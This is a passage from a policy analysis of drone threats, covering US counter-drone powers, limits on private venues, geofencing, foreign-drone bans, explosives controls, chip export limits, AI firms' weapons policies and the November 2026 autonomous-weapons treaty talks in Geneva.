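Police leaders argue that they cannot wait for federal teams. At the Police Executive Research Forum's meeting in May, Austin's police chief, Lisa Davis, called for faster progress towards solutions. Sean Patterson, who heads the University of Tennessee's police, described a stadium that holds 101,915 people, with 20,000 or 30,000 more outside on match days. The National Football League has connected its drone detectors to stadium cameras, which turn automatically towards a detected drone, but relies on state and local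 officers to find the pilots.

Police have a strong case for more capacity but a weaker one for broader legal powers, because hardly any officers have yet used the powers Congress has just granted. The most urgent problem is the shortage of training places, and the attorney general can already authorise courses at other sites. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, want the final rule to require more training sites, or at least a plan for expansion.

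Another objection, besides privacy, is that drone owners could lose aircraft that were flying lawfully. More than a million drones were registered in the United States by December 2024, and even trained observers mistake other things for drones. Paul Goldenberg, a Homeland Security adviser, told the University of Virginia's summit that officers in New Jersey had seen fifty drones come in off the coast, and that police chiefs and prosecutors wrongly assumed they had the authority to respond. He concluded that the law needed to change.

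Federal agencies received more than 5,000 tips about drone sightings in New Jersey and nearby states in late 2024, which produced about 100 leads, and concluded that people had seen lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). They also confirmed a few drones over military sites. If local police had been free to jam anything they thought was a drone, they might have interfered with airliners.

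The risk to aviation is the hardest objection to dismiss, since federal equipment allegedly caused false collision alerts near Washington in 2025. The interim rule addresses this risk fairly well on paper. Officers must make reasonable efforts to confirm that a target is not a known, authorised aircraft, and somebody must keep track of other air traffic during an operation. Harrison (2026), in *Counter-UAS and the ever-evolving low-altitude airspace*, an article from a helicopter industry body, describes the rule overall as a structured framework. Only the incident reports can show whether busy local officers will follow it.

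The government could address some of these concerns without slowing the police down. It could publish how many drones each agency stops and how many turn out to be harmless, which would reveal little about tactics. These figures would make it much easier for Congress to decide whether to renew the local powers, which otherwise expire at the end of 2031. The government could also ask Congress to extend the fines to serious privacy breaches.

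### What a private person or venue may do

A private person may not jam, hack, net or shoot a drone, and the SAFER SKIES Act did not change this. The Department of Justice's 2020 *Interagency Issues Advisory on Use of Technology* set out the federal laws that apply to companies and other private bodies. Even selling or possessing some counter-drone equipment could be illegal, according to AVweb's *Agencies Issue Advisory On Drone Detection Tech*.

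Venues are in much the same position. Amusement parks campaigned for the Act, and Amusement Today's *Safer Skies Act strengthens drone protections for parks* welcomed it, but it did not give parks "carte blanche" (DroneXL, 2026). It lets them work with the police rather than stop drones themselves.

A venue can still watch the sky with cameras, microphones and radar, although a radar may need a radio licence. It can put up fixed netting, which the interim rule treats as an ordinary barrier that pilots have to avoid. It can also ask a trained police agency for protection well before an event, and find out who will search for the pilot.

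It is unclear whether private owners may lawfully use radio detectors. Crenshaw and Roberti complain that the interim rule lists cameras, microphones and radar as needing no special authority but omits radio receivers, and that separate guidance seems to forbid systems that intercept and analyse a drone's signals. In May 2026 the FAA proposed letting the owners of some sites apply for drone flight restrictions. Applicants would have to describe drone flights near the site over the previous two years and be able to receive Remote ID broadcasts. Many would need radio equipment of uncertain legality to describe those flights.

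The Chamber of Commerce has an interest in easier rules for business, but it is right that owners need a clear answer. A venue considering a radio detector should get legal advice about what the equipment records rather than rely on the seller's assurance. Reading the public Remote ID broadcast is much less likely to cause legal trouble than decoding a pilot's video or commands.

Airports and infrastructure owners may eventually be allowed to stop drones themselves. Police must now report how many requests for protection they receive from these owners and how many they turn down. The Justice Department will use those figures to advise Congress on whether to give owners that power.

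## What can be prevented before a drone takes off?

Few places have officers who may lawfully bring down a drone, so a lot depends on what happens before takeoff. Rules about where people can fly and which models they can buy mostly affect people who obey rules. Warnings from people who know a would-be attacker, and the difficulty of getting explosives, have probably done more to prevent attacks than any limit built into a drone.

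| Measure | Whom it can stop | Whom it is unlikely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing with hard limits | Careless pilots near airports and other mapped sites | Stalkers, and anyone who disables it |
| US limits on foreign-made drones | Buyers who want a new foreign model | Anyone who owns a drone or buys an approved one |
| Ban on armed civilian drones | Companies and reckless hobbyists | Someone already willing to kill |
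| Explosives controls | Plotters who have to buy materials | Attackers with guns or unarmed drones |
| Tip-offs | Plotters whose families or friends notice | People who plan alone and in secret |
| Limits on chips | Armies that need thousands | A small group that needs one |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Governments that join, and their arms makers | Governments that stay out, and criminals |

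### Geofencing

Geofencing software stops a drone near restricted places or warns its pilot. DJI, which has around 70 per cent of the world's consumer drone market, introduced no-fly zones in 2013. Two years later, after close calls at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring the technology in every drone sold in America. The bill stalled, according to Leswing (2015), so geofencing remained voluntary and DJI could withdraw it.

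DJI has since turned its hard limits into warnings, in Europe in early 2024 and in the United States in early 2025. It began doing the same everywhere else on 17 November 2025 (DJI, 2025). DroneXL (2025) called it the company's biggest airspace change in more than ten years. Pilots who once needed DJI's permission to take off in a no-fly zone now see a warning and can still fly.

DJI gives some good reasons. American pilots can get instant official approval to fly near many airports, but they still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to unlock the drone. Police and rescue teams had to wait too. DJI's airport maps didn't always match the FAA's. The company also says there was no evidence of increased risk after the European change, but it gives no figures.

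DJI also says that regulators have never made geofencing compulsory, while Paterson and Khalil write that European, British, American and Japanese rules all require it. DJI is closer to the truth about hard limits, which stop a drone from entering restricted airspace. The EU regulation that Paterson and Khalil cite requires many drones to warn pilots about restricted airspace, as DJI's still do, and the American Remote ID rule is about identifying drones.

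Hard limits never stopped determined people, who could "jailbreak" the software or fly another make of drone. They were mainly useful for keeping careless pilots away. In the earlier example of 1,000 flights near a stadium, one of them hostile, officers flagged about 50 harmless flights. If hard limits kept 800 of the harmless pilots on the ground, officers would flag only about ten harmless flights, and the chance that a flagged flight was hostile would rise from 2 to about 9 per cent.

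Governments could therefore reasonably require hard limits at a few sites, such as airports, prisons and stadiums on match days. Automatically unlocking drones for anyone with official approval would resolve most of DJI's complaint about delays. Paterson and Khalil want countries to coordinate such safety rules, which makes sense because people can buy a drone abroad.

Geofencing protects places on a map, so it does almost nothing for an individual such as Lynlee Thorne, whose farm would not have been on any list of sensitive sites.

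### Limits on what people can buy

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, which keeps those models off the American market. The rule covers drones and essential drone parts from every foreign country, although Paterson and Khalil describe it as a measure against DJI. According to FCC (2025), the national security agencies behind the rule feared attacks, unauthorised surveillance and dependence on foreign suppliers.

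The rule leaves many drones available. Shops may keep selling models that the FCC had already approved, and owners may keep flying the drones they have. The FCC then exempted drones on a Pentagon-approved list, and those that count as American-made under federal purchasing rules, until 1 January 2027 (FCC, 2026). In July 2026 it proposed also banning the import and marketing of previously approved products from nine companies. That ban would not stop people from flying drones they already own (sUAS News, *FCC Drone Import & Marketing Ban*, 2026).

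The rule is poorly suited to stopping stalkers and terrorists. It might prevent a foreign government from exploiting drones that Americans own, but an American-made drone can follow or hit a person as well as a Chinese-made one. If cheap drones become scarce, a few impulsive buyers may give up, but Americans already own plenty of drones. Many police and rescue teams also depend on DJI models.

#### Printed parts

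Home-made parts largely fall outside these rules, because the FCC approves devices that emit radio signals and a 3D-printed plastic frame emits none. Paterson and Khalil want governments to make specific policies on 3D printing.

A rule on 3D printing drone parts seems hard to write. A bracket for a camera and a bracket for a weapon may be nearly the same shape, so software that blocked suspicious designs would either miss dangerous ones or obstruct thousands of hobbyists. The frame is also among the easiest parts of a drone to replace. Police would probably gain more by treating printed drone parts as evidence when they find them alongside explosives or threats.

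### The ban on armed civilian drones

The 2018 federal law against flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" carries a civil fine of up to $25,000 per violation. The law does very little to deter a terrorist, who would already face a far worse prison sentence for murder or bombing. It is more useful against people who might otherwise think arming a drone was legal, such as a hobbyist who wants to film himself firing a gun from one. It also discourages companies from selling armed drones to the public, since customers could not lawfully fly them without the FAA's permission.

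The law bans flying an armed drone, so a plotter who has only built one hasn't broken it. To act before takeoff, police need other laws, such as the conspiracy laws prosecutors used in the White House case.

### Explosives and tip-offs

Explosives are harder to get than drones. The men accused of plotting against the White House fights allegedly had one drone but still needed money for explosives a week before the event. Governments license commercial explosives, and EU law restricts some chemicals that people could use to make them. Since 2021, sellers in the EU have had to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

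These controls work as well against a bomb in a rucksack as against one on a drone, which is a good reason to fund them. They are weakest where stolen or leftover munitions are plentiful, such as in a war zone or a region with powerful cartels. They also do not help against an attacker who uses guns.

Tycen Proper's mother, who had no equipment or legal powers, called the police about her son. Daily Planet DC's *Five men arrested in alleged plot to bomb and sniper-attack UFC event* (2026) reports that some of the group allegedly planned to gather in Virginia two or three days later. An initial search of one suspect's phone found at least 23 people discussing preparations on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Encryption protected the messages from outsiders, but investigators could read them because they had a member's phone. The investigation spread to at least 12 FBI field offices.

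A tip about a person is usually more useful than a tip about a drone, since few of the drone sightings reported over New Jersey in 2024 produced leads. A relative can notice things no sensor detects, such as a teenager stocking up on ammunition.

Tip-offs fail when an attacker confides in nobody, or when relatives notice something but don't report it. Parents may well hesitate to call if doing so could send their child to prison for life, as it could in this case. Police would probably receive more calls if they could offer help before a crime has happened.

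### Can governments keep the chips away?

As Ruberry notes, it is hard to deny an adversary technology that resellers stock, such as the Nvidia module in drones like the one that hit the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. The module is legal to buy in most countries. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion article by Matthew Rosenquist, notes that Nvidia did not design it for weapons. It interprets camera images well on little power, which is just as useful on a delivery robot.

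Export controls could still slow an army. A country that wanted 100,000 autonomous drones a year would need as many modules, and orders of that size are easier to notice. Manufacturers could trace the serial numbers of captured modules to the distributors that sold them and cut off the worst offenders. This would raise the price and delay deliveries, but Russia could turn to other chips.

None of this would affect a small group in a peaceful country, which can legally buy the one module it needs, or a stalker whose drone has a built-in follow function.

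### What software makers forbid

DJI's stance against military use is hard to enforce because the company has little control over a drone after selling it. Open-source projects have even less control. The project behind ArduPilot, a widely used free autopilot program, asks its developers not to help turn it into a weapon, but the program's licence lets anyone use and change the code for any purpose. A stricter licence might deter an arms company, but an armed group would ignore it.

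AI companies have more control because most of their customers use models that run on the companies' own computers. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services to develop weapons, and Anthropic's policies contain a similar ban. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. But companies cannot enforce such rules on models that people download and run themselves, and the software that recognises people in a drone's video is usually a much smaller program that anyone can download.

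Published tests of whether AI assistants help attackers have concentrated on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so any estimate for drones is a judgement. AI assistants probably add little risk from someone who wants to fly a shop-bought drone at a person, because he needs no help. They add more risk from someone who wants a drone to find its own targets. That requires advanced coding, which Paterson and Khalil expected to hold most plotters back, but coding is one of the things AI assistants do best.

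A refusal policy is also hard to apply here. A request for help with explosives is an obvious warning sign, but a request for help tracking a person in a video could come from a student, a film-maker or a stalker. A company is more likely to tell them apart if it looks at a customer's requests over several weeks instead of judging each one alone, but this gives the customer less privacy.

The overall risk is probably moderate and rising. It would rise much faster if AI could also supply the explosives and do the testing, but both still require physical work that neighbours and police may notice.

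### What the law of war already forbids

The law of war bans deliberate attacks on civilians. It also forbids attacking a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and it requires soldiers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. These rules apply to every weapon, and according to ThePrint, governments agree that this includes autonomous ones. The dispute is over whether the rules are enough.

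Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. The treaty has separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. By custom, its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol.

In September 2026 an expert group agreed on elements for a future agreement. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, but campaigners objected that it left out weapons designed to strike people. The coalition Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that governments had diluted the text in the final hours (Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*).

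### The conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Support was broad, as 163 countries had voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Peru's ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

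In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who followed the conference closely, describes how the proposal was weakened. He works for Lex International, which favours a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every operative part of it was in dispute. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

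The experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an agreement, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC (2026)).

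The critics have the better case. Governments committed for the first time to writing a text, but Russia and the United States can still veto a binding version in 2028, and armies are already using the weapons.

Supporters of a treaty could try to get round the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) notes that any member may formally propose a new protocol, and that the UN must call a negotiating conference if a majority, at least 65 members, agrees. The coalition counts 98 countries that support binding rules or are open to them, though they might not all vote for that conference. Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither ban, and in 2025 five countries near Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty.

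### Should weapons that target people be banned?

The UN and the Red Cross want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, as well as those designed to target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). They argue on moral grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, a step that the heads of both organisations called a "moral red line" in August 2026 (The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

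Software still cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, or notice that a soldier is trying to surrender. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the Red Cross warns that users will probably not know exactly who or what the weapon will strike. This uncertainty makes it harder to convict someone of attacking civilians, because prosecutors generally have to show that he meant to. A commander who released a drone over a town could say that he expected it to find soldiers. If the weapon itself were illegal, prosecutors would only have to show that he used it.

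Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary standards. The strongest point in their favor is that the worst documented attacks were already illegal. The pilots who chased civilians in Kherson broke a clear rule that a new treaty would not have made clearer. Rosenquist wants international rules but thinks autonomous weapons have legitimate uses, such as defending airspace and keeping soldiers out of danger. A ban would also be hard to verify, because an army could remove the need for human approval with a software change.

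These arguments are convincing against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but much less so against a ban on those that target people. Ukraine's interceptors would remain legal because they attack aircraft. Each side would lose a weapon that might spare its own pilots, but its soldiers would no longer face such weapons.

However, the software in the Zaporizhzhia strike was probably looking for an object, so the narrower ban on targeting people would not have covered it. Limits on where armies may use autonomous weapons, such as a ban on releasing them over towns, would have protected the three victims better.

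### Would a treaty affect terrorists and criminals?

The law of war also binds organised armed groups fighting in a conflict, but not a stalker or a lone extremist in a peaceful city. Ordinary criminal law already forbids what such people do, and a treaty signed by governments would affect them only indirectly.

The UN resolution of November 2025, which 156 countries supported, named the spread of autonomous weapons to "non-State actors" as a concern (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). A treaty could require its members to criminalise building or selling such weapons and to guard the ones they already have. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass similar national criminal laws.

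The comparison is imperfect because governments can watch the trade in a limited number of dangerous chemicals, while hobby shops sell most of the parts of an autonomous drone. A treaty would do more to keep finished military weapons out of armed groups' hands, if it led armies to make fewer of them. It could do very little about the skills that veterans of the war in Ukraine are already taking to other countries.
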